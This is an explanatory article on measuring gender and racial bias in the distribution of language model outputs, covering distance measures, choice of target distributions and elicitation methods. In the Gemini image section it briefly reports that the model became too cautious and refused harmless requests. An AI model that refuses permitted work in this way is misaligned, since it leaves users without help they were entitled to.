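# Measuring bias in the distribution of a language model's outputs over attributes such as gender and race

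## What is measured: repeated answers compared with a target

A language model continues a prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until the answer is complete. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) represents the possible answers as a tree, where each complete answer is the end of a branch and the model spreads probability over the branches. For any one prompt, the probabilities of all complete answers add up to one. Someone who sends the same prompt a hundred times therefore draws a hundred answers from the same distribution and can count how often each kind of answer appears.

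Researchers use such counts to study social bias. Suppose someone asks a model 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation, to write a story about a nurse, and the nurse is a woman in 90 of the stories and a man in 10. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same example, 100 independent requests for a story about a nurse in the UK, to introduce the term distribution bias, which means the difference between the observed distribution of outputs and a target distribution. The 90 to 10 split is invented, but models have produced more uneven ones. In *LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024), men made up between 0% and 5% of the characters that Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B produced for nurses.

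An *attribute* is a property with a fixed set of categories, such as gender, race or sentiment, that a model's output can express. An *attribute question* is a prompt that leaves an attribute unspecified but whose answer expresses it. "Write a story about a nurse" is an attribute question for gender, but "Write a story about a male nurse" is not, because it specifies the gender. The *output distribution* is the share of a model's answers in each category when someone asks the same question repeatedly, for example 0.9 women and 0.1 men. The *target distribution* is the set of shares against which a researcher scores the output distribution, such as equal shares, the shares in labour statistics, or any others the researcher has reason to want.

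### Total variation distance

To score the nurse stories, a researcher needs one number for the gap between two sets of shares. A common choice is the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares. For output shares P and target shares Q over categories i:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

With equal shares as the target, the nurse example gives ½ × (|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) = ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4.

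The factor of one half is needed because a surplus in one category is always a deficit in others, so the plain sum counts the same discrepancy twice. With this factor, TV is the smallest fraction of the answers that would have to change category for the output to match the target. In the example, 40 of the 100 stories would have to change.

TV runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. When the target is equal shares, the maximum is lower. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang et al., 2022) notes that it is (k − 1)/k for k categories, which is 0.5 for two genders and about 0.67 for the three racial groups in its benchmark. A gender score of 0.4 is therefore four fifths of the maximum, which is easy to miss on a scale from 0 to 1. TV also has no sign, so a model that wrote 10 women and 90 men would score 0.4, the same as one that wrote 90 women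 and 10 men.

### Why no single story is an error

The score measures the stories as a set. Meeting the target would mean changing 40 of the 90 stories about women, but any 40 would do, and nothing in the text of one story marks it as part of the surplus. Any reader who asked for one story and received one about a woman has no ground for complaint.

Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, distinguish instance harms, which come from a single output such as a slur, from distributional harms, which show only over many independent outputs. The sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless, but a model that makes doctors male more often than any other gender, when the context doesn't specify gender, may do harm in aggregate. The harm can also come from what the outputs leave out. Weidinger and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*,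 give the example of a system that writes fantasy stories with male villains but never female ones.

Rules about individual outputs do not cover this kind of pattern. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the paper on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, makes this point about Sparrow's rule against stereotypes. A chatbot that obeys the rule will not state that women make poor scientists, but it could still rarely mention a woman when users ask about notable scientists. The paper also cites earlier findings that measures against instance harms such as toxicity can make distributional harms worse, which is a reason to measure the two separately.

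Many well-known bias tests instead score each answer individually. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) lists StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs among the probability-based tests. Both pair a stereotyped sentence with an unstereotyped variant and record which one the model rates as more probable. BBQ, described in *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024), has 58,492 items with questions, such as who steals things, about a text that may not contain the answer. When the text doesn't contain it, the correct reply expresses uncertainty, and a single reply that names the stereotyped person counts as biased. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave models ambiguous sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and recorded which occupation the models took the pronoun to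 refer to. With a female pronoun, the models were on average 6.8 times more likely to pick the stereotypically female occupation.

These tests also produce an aggregate score, and Rauh and colleagues class both StereoSet and BBQ as tests of distributional harm. But each BBQ answer can be scored on its own, while a single story about a nurse can't be, because it has no correct answer.

A model that gives the same answer every time can therefore get a perfect result on BBQ, but on the nurse question it can match only a target that puts everything in one category. Such uniform answers occur in *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), which covers more than 1.5 million personas that four models generated for 41 occupations. Two of the models, DeepSeek and Mistral, gave every persona in the typical occupation the same gender. In such an occupation, TV against equal shares is 0.5, the maximum, whichever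 gender it is.

### The choices that fix a score

A TV of 0.4 for the nurse stories depends on both the model and the researcher's choice of target, elicitation method, labelling method, distance measure and averaging method. Changing any one of these choices can change the score even if the model stays the same.

The makeup of the US workforce is an obvious alternative to equal shares as the target. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* uses 2023 labour statistics, in which about 87% of American nurses are women. Against that target, the same 100 stories score ½ × (0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03, so a model that looked badly skewed against equal shares now looks almost perfect. People disagree about which target is right, and calculating the score does not resolve that disagreement.

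The **elicitation method** is how a researcher obtains the output distribution, whether by reading token probabilities, sampling repeatedly, or asking the model to state the shares. Suppose someone asks the model that wrote the nurse stories what proportion of nurses are women, and it answers 87%. Based on that answer, its TV is 0.37 against equal shares and zero against the workforce, although its stories have not changed. Real gaps between the shares a model states and those in its outputs can be much wider. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models reproduced national gender patterns when asked about them directly but leaned towards men when they generated media in local languages.

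Sampling settings also affect the score. Temperature controls how random a model's draws are, and a low temperature favours whatever was already likely. If the nurse's gender depended on a choice between two words with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would change those probabilities to about 0.99 and 0.01, and the score against equal shares would rise from 0.4 to about 0.49. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, sampled stories about workers from the open model OLMo 3 at four temperatures and found that higher temperatures lowered the odds of a female character.

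**Labelling.** A person or program has to read the attribute from the text. Liang and colleagues count gendered words across all outputs instead of classifying each story. Suppose every nurse story contains eight words for the nurse's own gender and four for the other, because it also mentions someone of that gender. The 100 stories then contain 760 female and 440 male words, so the female share is 63% and TV against equal shares drops to 0.13. Gadhia and colleagues rejected pronoun counting because 15.9% of the narratives in their validation set were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns.

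The measured bias also depends on how a researcher counts texts that fit no category. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, three judge models scored 201 short love stories that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote about a nurse. The average score was 0.726 for "the nurse is female" and 0.017 for "the nurse is male", which leaves about a quarter of the total unassigned. Dropping that quarter gives a TV of 0.48 against equal shares, while splitting it evenly between women and men gives 0.35.

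**Distance measure.** Jiang and colleagues use the mean absolute error, which is the average absolute difference per category. It equals TV when there are two categories and is smaller when there are more. Other measures have different scales. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which uses logarithms of ratios, is 0.37 for the nurse example. The choice of measure can also depend on the kind of attribute. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) applies TV to unordered categories and the Wasserstein distance to ordered ones such as rating scales.

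Most studies cover more than one occupation. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about nurses, 90 with a woman and 10 with a man, and 100 about carpenters, 10 with a woman and 90 with a man. The average total variation (TV) distance from equal shares is 0.4. The average *signed* deviation is zero, because the surplus of women among nurses cancels the surplus of men among carpenters. Pooling all 200 stories before scoring also gives zero. Liang and colleagues average the unsigned distances over a list of professions. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) averages signed deviations from labour statistics over 106 occupations, and reports that all ten models it studied produced a smaller share of men than in the statistics. A signed average shows the direction of the overall deviation, which TV does not, but deviations in opposite directions can cancel out.

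### Where the measurement comes from

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, contains the best-known early version of this measurement. Brown and colleagues gave the model fragments such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities that a male word (man, male) or a female one came next, rather than sampling stories. Of 388 occupations, 83% leaned male; those that leaned female included nurse, midwife, receptionist and housekeeper. They then averaged the logarithm of the female-to-male ratio over all occupations, with zero meaning balance. The average was −1.11, which, assuming natural logarithms, means that female words were typically about a third as likely as male ones. The average also depended on the wording of the prompt, falling to −2.14 when they inserted "competent" before the occupation, compared with −1.15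 for "incompetent".

Other developers adopted the test. The 2022 paper on Megatron-Turing NLG, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, reported a score of −0.77 and compared it with GPT-3's. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), on DeepMind's model Gopher, showed that the choice of words affected the result, since measured bias was substantially lower with only "male" and "female" than with a longer list of gendered words. All of these tests implicitly used equal probability as the target. Liang and colleagues made the target explicit in 2022, when they defined bias in representation as the total variation distance between the observed shares and a reference distribution, which is uniform by default but can be replaced.

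A year earlier, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) had already used labour statistics as a target in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*. They collected 396,000 sentence completions from the small version of GPT-2, then the most downloaded text generation model on HuggingFace. Unlike in the nurse example, the prompt fixed the gender, often together with an ethnicity, a religion or another trait, and the model supplied the job, as in "The woman works as a". They sent the same number of prompts for every group, but the American workforce is not evenly divided, so they had to rescale the counts to calculate the share of women in each job. They could match 44 of the 50 most frequent jobs to official titles.

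GPT-2 followed the real distribution fairly closely and erred towards parity. In jobs where fewer than a quarter of workers are women, it put the female share 8.7 percentage points too high on average, and in jobs where more than three quarters are women, it put the share 6.5 points too low. The same completions also concentrated women in fewer occupations, with eight jobs making up half of the answers for women and sixteen making up half for men. Comparing gender shares job by job, which is all the nurse measurement does, would not have revealed this concentration.

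Researchers still compare model outputs with labour data, and they now often find that the outputs overrepresent women. Gadhia and colleagues compared OLMo 3's stories about 15 occupations with American labour figures for 2025 and found a larger share of women in the stories for all but the most male-dominated jobs. Part of the contrast with GPT-3 may come from the method, since next-word probabilities and whole stories can give different results. Gadhia and colleagues treat the labour figures as a reference point, not as a target that models should match. Five years earlier, Kirk and colleagues had asked whether a language model should reflect the existing inequalities between occupations or correct for them, and had left the question open.

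## Choosing the target distribution

A researcher must choose a target before calculating a score, and Kirk and colleagues left open which target to use. Results from *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) show how much the score depends on this choice. The researchers asked six current language models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual American chief executives and 49.8% of American residents, and would make up 50.0% under an equal split between two genders. TV for the six models therefore ranges from 0.44 to 0.67 when the target is the chief executive workforce, and from 0.27 to 0.50 when it is either the resident population or an equal split.

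All three comparisons show a surplus of women among chief executives. For the nurse stories, by contrast, the verdict depended on the target.

### Equal shares, population shares and workforce shares

Equal shares give every category the same weight. One argument for them is that a request for a story about a nurse, for example, contains no information about gender and so gives no reason to favour one gender over another. A further argument concerns readers. *Generating the Modal Worker* cites research in which people who did not see themselves in a profession were less likely to think it attainable, and in which role models who defied a stereotype raised motivation and confidence. Equal shares therefore suit teaching material and careers brochures, which aim to widen a reader's idea of who does a job.

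A target based on population shares represents each group in proportion to its share of a place's residents, even in jobs that few of its members hold today. This suits fiction set in a present-day country, where the characters together depict its society.

The researcher still has to decide which population to use as the target. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) compared faces from eight image generators with the world population, which they estimate is about 11% White. They also compared Western models with American and European statistics, and Chinese models with Chinese ones. In the census figures that Zheng and colleagues use, 58% of Americans are White and not Hispanic. A model whose faces were 80% White would be 69 percentage points above the world share but only 22 points above the American one. Researchers could also choose a country's citizens,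 the intended audience, speakers of the prompt's language or the people who use the system.

The argument for using workforce shares is that they accurately describe the people who currently hold a job. Someone who generates a thousand imaginary nurses to test a staffing plan needs them to resemble real nurses. The same reasoning applies to medical statistics, where the relevant group is patients. If a disease affects nine women for every man, an evenly split set of invented cases would mislead students about who gets it. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, give healthcare and fact-checking as areas where a model should follow real-world distributions.

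*Generating the Modal Worker* scores models against American labour statistics but calls the statistics "a descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal", because outputs that match them can make existing inequalities look natural. The statistics also limit what a researcher can score, since they have only two gender categories and no figures for combinations such as Black women. Their race categories overlap, so the shares can add up to more than 100%, and a researcher has to regroup the categories or rescale the shares before calculating TV.

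### User-specified targets and no target

Another option is to let users choose the target distribution. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) presents a system that does this for image generators. Users can choose equal shares, regional or global statistics, or a custom distribution. If they choose statistics, a language model looks up the shares and returns them with sources and a confidence estimate. The system then writes a separate prompt for each group in those proportions. Where no statistics exist, as for "a happy person", the system defaults to equal shares over six skin-tone types, which users can override.

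Nizam and Davis aim to record the user's choice of target so that others can check and contest it. They do not claim to find the correct target, and they accept that a user may choose a biased one. Recording the target works well for a publisher with a stated policy on its illustrations, because the score then measures compliance with that policy. But the target has to use the same categories as the labels. Their system provides statistics by race and ethnicity, while their evaluation measures skin tone, so they could calculate a distance only for targets set in skin tones.

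Users can specify corrective targets, which deliberately raise a group above its population share. Zheng and colleagues give a simple method, which multiplies each group's population share by a weight and then rescales the shares to add up to one. If a group makes up 10% of the population and has a weight of 3 while everyone else has a weight of 1, its target is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. Wanting to make minorities more visible is not specific enough to define a target, because the user must also choose which groups to raise, by how much, and which groups' shares to lower. Group size alone doesn't determine which groups qualify, since a small group may face no disadvantage and a large one may face a great deal.

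A researcher can also measure how concentrated the answers are without choosing a target. The usual measure is entropy, which for two categories runs from 0, when every answer is the same, to 1, when the answers split evenly. The nurse stories, with 90 women and 10 men, have an entropy of 0.47. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, gender entropy averages 0.66 in the real workforce of 41 occupations, but only 0.15 in Mistral's personas and 0.45 in Gemini 2.5's. Entropy is enough for someone who wants to know whether a model keeps writing the same character, such as a novelist who wants variety but no particular proportions.

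Entropy doesn't depend on which group is in the majority. Women are 20% of American software developers and 85% of the software developers in Gemini 2.5's outputs. These distributions have similar entropies, 0.72 and 0.61, even though the total variation distance between them is 0.65. Treating higher entropy as better also reintroduces a target of equal shares, because entropy is highest when shares are equal.

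### The same models under two targets

Shrestha and Srinivasan measured how much the judgment of whether a model is biased can depend on the target distribution. They distinguish two views of bias. Computer scientists usually count any departure from an even split as bias, even when the model matches the real world. Psychologists, according to Shrestha and Srinivasan, would call such a model accurate, because they define bias as a departure from reality.

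They took 225 professions from American labour statistics for 2024. In 90 of these, at most 30% of workers are women, in another 90 at least 70% are, and the remaining 45 are close to balanced. They built sentences such as "this woman works as a carpenter" from six templates and 11 pairs of gendered words. They converted the models' scores for the male and female versions of each sentence into a gender distribution for each profession, and calculated its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from each target. The table gives the averages over 45 professions they set aside for testing. The three BERT models are older systems that fill in missing words, while the Llama and Qwen models continue a text.

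| Model | Against equal shares | Against labour statistics |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.032 | 0.107 |
| BERT-base | 0.096 | 0.136 |
| BERT-large | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0004 | 0.123 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0008 | 0.118 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0009 | 0.118 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.002 | 0.116 |

The Llama and Qwen models show almost no bias when measured against equal shares, but clear bias when measured against labour statistics. The choice of target can also reverse a ranking. For example, DistilBERT is less biased than BERT-large when the target is equal shares, but more biased when the target is labour statistics.

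However, under Shrestha and Srinivasan's formula for scoring against labour statistics, a model that gave exactly 50–50 for every job would score 0.18 in a profession where 10% of workers are women, and zero in a balanced one. Llama 3.1 8B averages 0.181 in the male-dominated professions and 0.001 in the balanced ones. Its score therefore mostly measures how far the labour statistics are from an even split, and we can learn little from it about the model except that its split is nearly even.

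That even split may be partly due to the method, because swapping "man" for "woman" changes the probability of a whole sentence only slightly. *LLM Bias Evaluation* found that in free text written by Llama 3 70B, an earlier model of the same family, at most 5% of nurses were men.

Shrestha and Srinivasan then trained two of the Llama models towards the labour statistics. The score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.118 to 0.051, which they report as a reduction in bias. But the model had started almost exactly at equal shares, so the training must have moved it away from them, and a researcher who used equal shares as the target would report an increase in bias. Shrestha and Srinivasan acknowledge that real-world targets can preserve inequality, and ask for a justification in each case.

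### Four decisions behind a target

What such a justification should contain is the subject of Zheng and colleagues' paper. They argue that accurate statistics describe a population but do not by themselves tell anyone what a model's outputs ought to look like. To get from one to the other, a researcher has to make and defend four decisions:

1. What the outputs distribute, for what purpose, and what counts as one output. In their own case, repeated answers distribute the possibility of appearing in a role, the purpose is ordinary portrayal of the contemporary world, and each main character counts once.
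2. Whose representation matters, and why. The relevant people might be those who live in a country or those who hold a job there.
3. How to divide the shares among those people, for example by giving each person equal weight.
4. Which data source and categories turn that rule into numbers.

A researcher who cannot defend all four of these decisions has no target to score against. Even with a defensible target, concluding that the outputs are unfair requires further premises.

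For a prompt such as "a CEO in the United States", Zheng and colleagues accept US residents as the relevant population. The model is inventing a character in a named society, and they assume that leaving out members of that society matters. On this reading, the place determines whose representation counts, and the job only describes the character.

Workforce shares should be the target only if the stated aim is to reproduce the workforce, as in a simulation or a historical reconstruction. These shares result from schooling, barriers to entry, hiring practices and discrimination, and we cannot tell from the figures which of these influences should carry over into fiction. A model can also describe a chief executive's work accurately without reproducing the gender ratio of current chief executives.

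If the relevant people are residents and each has equal weight, the target for each category is its share of the population. This share doesn't depend on the job, so American nurses, engineers and chief executives all have the same target, 49.8% women.

### Why equal shares depend on the categories

Equal shares are an unusual target because they give equal weight to categories instead of people, so the target changes whenever someone redefines the categories.

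Wei and colleagues began with five race categories: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino. The software that labelled the faces was less accurate on Indian and Latino faces, so they merged both, along with Middle Eastern faces, into a category called "Others". Their target was population shares, so the target for "Others" was the sum of its groups' shares. If they had instead given each category an equal share, the merger would have cut the combined target for Indian and Latino faces from 40% to less than 25%, only because the software labelled them less accurately.

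Splitting a category can also change the score. Suppose a model's faces are 25% White, 25% Black, 25% Asian and 25% "Others", with "Others" made up equally of Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces. Against equal shares over these four categories, TV is zero. If a researcher splits "Others" into its three parts, the target becomes 16.7% for each of six categories, and TV for the same faces is 0.25. When the target is population shares, splitting a category leaves the combined target for its members unchanged, so the score can rise only if the model's proportions within that category differ from the population's.

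Gender has the same problem. Adding a non-binary category lowers the equal-shares target for women from a half to a third, however many people are non-binary. A target based on population shares would change only by the proportion of people who move into the new category.

When groups differ greatly in size, equal shares give each person in a small group far more weight than each person in a large one. Zheng and colleagues use religion figures for England and Wales with eight categories, so equal shares would be 12.5% each. Christians are 49% of the population and Buddhists 0.5%, so each Buddhist would count for about a hundred times as much as each Christian.

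### What changes when only the target changes

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark, AP-Bench, to measure the effect of this choice. It contains 51,840 outputs from closed models by three American companies (GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5) and from Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K3. Each model wrote about six occupations (doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, CEO and cleaner) in 12 places and two formats. Half of the prompts didn't mention demographics, and the other half told the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, but didn't specify them. The benchmark has 30 samples from each model for every combination of occupation, place, format and prompt type.

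The main results come from the prompts that asked for these attributes, because models seldom mentioned race, religion or orientation otherwise. The results therefore describe what models write when asked for these attributes, which may differ from what they write when not asked. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which, like TV, ranges from 0 to 1.

The divergence from population shares, averaged over race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, ranged from 0.508 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.606 for Qwen3.7-Max. Zheng and colleagues then replaced population shares with equal shares and kept the texts, labels and categories the same. The score for a given attribute, place, occupation and format changed by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model. With cut-offs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for an acceptable score, between 12.8% and 40.0% of the results switched between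 acceptable and unacceptable.

The models' overall averages changed much less. GPT-5.6's fell only from 0.561 to 0.493, because increases in some of its scores partly offset decreases in others. The ranking of the six models stayed the same except that Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max swapped the last two places. In this benchmark, the choice between the two targets can greatly change the result for one occupation in one country, but it has little effect on how the models rank.

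The same outputs can be much closer to one target than to the other. About 95% of Egyptians are Muslim, so a model that made every Egyptian character Muslim would have a TV of 0.05 from population shares and 0.86 from equal shares over seven religious categories. For sexual orientation, Claude Sonnet 5 diverged from population shares by 0.933. Heterosexual people make up at least 94% of every population in that comparison, so a divergence this large is possible only if very few of the characters were heterosexual. Its outputs were therefore closer to equal shares, which would make a quarter or a third of the characters heterosexual, depending on the categories.

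These figures exclude gender. Women and men each make up about half the population, so switching between equal shares and population shares has little effect. The important choice is whether to use workforce shares. In Zheng and colleagues' test on American stories whose prompts did not mention gender, replacing population shares with workforce shares changed the divergence for an occupation by 0.14 to 0.17 on average. If every nurse and every engineer in a set of stories is a woman, TV from population shares is 0.50 for both occupations. TV from workforce shares is 0.13 for nurses and 0.85 for engineers, since women are about 15% of American engineers.

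### The case for workforce shares

Someone who favors workforce shares as the target can accept the four decisions and still reject how Zheng and colleagues make them. Much of their conclusion depends on the purpose they declare. They concede that an evaluator could declare a different one, and need not treat residents as the relevant group just because the prompt says "in the United States". The prompt also names a job, so a reader could just as naturally take it to refer to people who hold that job in the United States.

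Giving each person equal weight does not settle the choice of target either, because the result depends on who is counted. Counting residents gives a target of about 50% women for nurses, while counting current nurses gives 87%. Workforce shares also pass the test that equal shares fail, since splitting a category does not change the combined share of its members. History is a weak reason to treat workforce shares differently from resident shares, because borders, migration and census practice have shaped resident populations too. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the purpose of the prompt.

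A harder problem is that Zheng and colleagues' target ignores the job. AP-Bench does not cover age, but if it did, giving every resident equal weight would require children to appear among chief executives in proportion to their share of the population. Zheng and colleagues do allow a target based on eligible or qualified people if someone defends it separately. That could exclude children, since age affects who can do the job, but the target would then depend on the job. For nurses, restricting the population to adults would barely change the gender target, whereas restricting it to people with a nursing qualification would probably bring it most of the way to the workforce figure.

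The defender can also argue that an even split can hide a real inequality. *Generating the Modal Worker* provides a parallel with pay. In 25 occupations with usable figures, American men earn a median of $7,592 a year more than women, but three of the four models typically gave male and female personas in the same occupation identical salaries. Anyone who used those personas to study pay would find no gap. Splitting each occupation evenly would hide occupational segregation in the same way. Zheng and colleagues themselves also say that reproducing the workforce need not imply approval of how it came about.

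These arguments are convincing where generated people stand in for real workers, as in product research or simulated surveys, and Zheng and colleagues would also accept workforce shares in those cases. The arguments are weaker for stories, because a story about a male nurse or a female chief executive is not inaccurate, and few readers see enough of a model's stories to infer anything about the labour market. Population shares seem the better default for open-ended fiction, though this depends on a premise that a reasonable person could reject.

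A developer often cannot tell which case applies, because a novelist and a market researcher may send the same prompt. The developer can score the same outputs against several targets without generating new text. When more than one target is defensible, Zheng and colleagues favour reporting the spread of scores rather than a single number.

### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 Google suspended the generation of images of people in its Gemini app, three weeks after launching the feature. Some images had shown people of color in historically implausible roles, including as Nazi soldiers. Raghavan (2024) explains in the company's own account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably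 does not want to see only one ethnicity.

According to Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". One such case is a prompt that specifies the person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog". This prompt already states the race, so it is not an attribute question for race, and the only suitable target puts every output in one category. Another case is a prompt set in a particular historical or cultural context, where the relevant group is the people of that time and place. Raghavan says that, separately, the model also became too cautious and refused harmless requests.

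Google did not say in its account what mix of people the tuning aimed for, so the account is not evidence for either equal shares or population shares in the case of the football players. The error was applying an aim that suited open prompts to prompts that called for something else. An evaluation with only open prompts could have missed this error and given the feature a good score.

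## Getting the output distribution from the model

After choosing a target distribution, a researcher needs the model's output distribution to compare with it. There are five common ways to measure it, and their results for the same model can differ so much that the choice of method determines whether the model looks biased.

### Five elicitation methods

The quickest method is to read the probabilities of the next token. A researcher asks the model whether the nurse in a story is (A) a woman or (B) a man, reads the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token of the answer, and rescales them to add up to one. If the whole answer is that one letter, a single query gives the same distribution as an unlimited number of samples at temperature 1. The method is similar to how software uses a model to make one-word decisions, such as when sorting job applications.

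Getting the output distribution from a model requires access that companies often restrict. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes that most providers reveal only the few most probable tokens, and that a distribution over 300 airport codes, each several tokens long, would take 300 to 900 passes through the model. One hosted model in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) provided no token probabilities and did not let users set the temperature. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model reasons before answering, the reasoning may already have determined the answer, so the probabilities that follow describe only that one line of reasoning.

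Sentence likelihoods apply the same idea to whole sentences, such as Shrestha and Srinivasan's pairs about a woman and a man in the same job. The researcher multiplies the token probabilities in each version, then divides each product by their sum to get its share. This measures which of two ready-made texts is more probable under the model. The method needs the probability of every token in those texts, which usually requires a model with publicly downloadable parameters. Few people use a chatbot this way, and the closest real use is software that ranks candidate sentences, as in speech recognition.

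The nurse example uses independent sampling. Anyone who can send prompts can use this method, and it works for stories and for models that reason before answering, although someone then has to read the attribute from each text. It measures what many separate users would receive. Its drawback is the large number of calls needed for rare categories.

A researcher can also ask for many answers in one reply, such as a list of 30 nurses. This requires only the ability to prompt the model, and it resembles a request for a cast of characters or a batch of invented patients. The answers are not independent, because the model conditions each one on the earlier ones.

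The last method is to ask the model to state the shares, for example as a percentage for each category. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) compares stated probabilities with sentence likelihoods. The advantages it lists for stated probabilities include that they need no access to token probabilities and that the model can reason before it gives a number. This method resembles real use in which a user asks for a statistic. But the model generates the percentages like any other text, and nothing in how it works forces them to match the shares in its stories.

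### Stated shares and produced shares

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) made the first systematic comparison of token probabilities, sequences of samples that the model writes in one reply, and distributions that the model states. In the first test, the prompt gave a biased coin's probability of heads and asked the model to simulate a flip. A model that followed the prompt would assign that probability to the token for heads, but the token probabilities were far off. The model came much closer when it wrote 30 flips in a row or stated the distribution.

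They then asked five models to answer survey questions as members of a particular group, such as Democrats, women or the people of a given country, and compared the results with real answers from that group. The questions came from American and international opinion surveys and from a new survey about which books people would read. For GPT-4, the mean TV was 0.229 for stated distributions, 0.278 for sequences of 30 answers and 0.550 for token probabilities. The token probabilities were worse than giving every option the same probability, which would have scored 0.363.

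The sequences were at a disadvantage, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would have scored 0.115 on average. The token probabilities scored badly largely because nearly all the probability was on one or two options. Flattening them with a higher temperature lowered GPT-4's score to 0.273, but Llama 3 70B's only from 0.495 to 0.469, so overconfidence cannot fully explain the poor scores.

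Later work on simulated surveys supports this. In *SimBench* (2025), stated distributions outperformed token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model tested. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compares eight ways of producing survey answers on ten models and advises against using token probabilities.

This advice is for people who want the best estimate of human opinion. Someone measuring bias wants to know what the model produces, so a method isn't better just because it brings the score closer to the target.

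In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared stated distributions with token probabilities by asking three models to predict how people in 66 countries and regions had answered the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. A model that always gives its most probable answer would never output the option it rated highest on those questions. Liu and colleagues treat the stated distribution as a measure of knowledge and the token probabilities as a measure of behaviour.

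Stated distributions are also biased. In the same study, they were flatter than the human answers, while the token probabilities were much more concentrated. Mongolia ranked second of the 66 in how well its answers matched the stated distributions of OLMo 3.1 32B, because Mongolian answers happened to be spread almost evenly. The model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. For the same reason, a model that states nearly equal percentages would score well against equal shares, even if the stories it writes are skewed.

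### Base models and post-trained models

How much the methods disagree depends on how the model was trained. A base model is trained only to predict text, while a post-trained model is trained further to follow instructions and act as an assistant. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economics questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys. In one test, the model stated the distribution of answers. In the other, it answered many times in free text as an individual participant, and another language model assigned each reply to one of the four options. The table gives the mean TV from the real answers, where a uniform guess scores 0.271.

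| Model | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained | Individual answers, base | Individual answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

The two methods give similar scores for the base models. But the post-trained Qwen3 14B and OLMo 3 32B do much better than a uniform guess when they state the distribution, and much worse than one when they answer as individuals. The post-trained OLMo 3 7B does worse than a uniform guess with both methods, though only slightly worse when it states the distribution. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, had the lowest score for stated distributions, 0.142, but Grief-Albert and colleagues did not test it on individual answers.

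The two tests differ in more than the elicitation method. Only the prompts for stated distributions listed the options, and the program that sorted the free-text replies agreed only moderately well with a human expert. However, Grief-Albert and colleagues found the same advantage for base models when they used token probabilities instead of sorted replies, so sorting errors are unlikely to explain the advantage. The post-trained models also repeated themselves even at a sampling temperature of 1.5, which should have made their answers more varied.

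Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, traced the change through training. They gave the same sampling tasks to the versions of OLMo 2 that its developers released from each stage. The mean TV from the requested distribution rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after three successive stages of post-training. Further training does not always raise the TV. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540.

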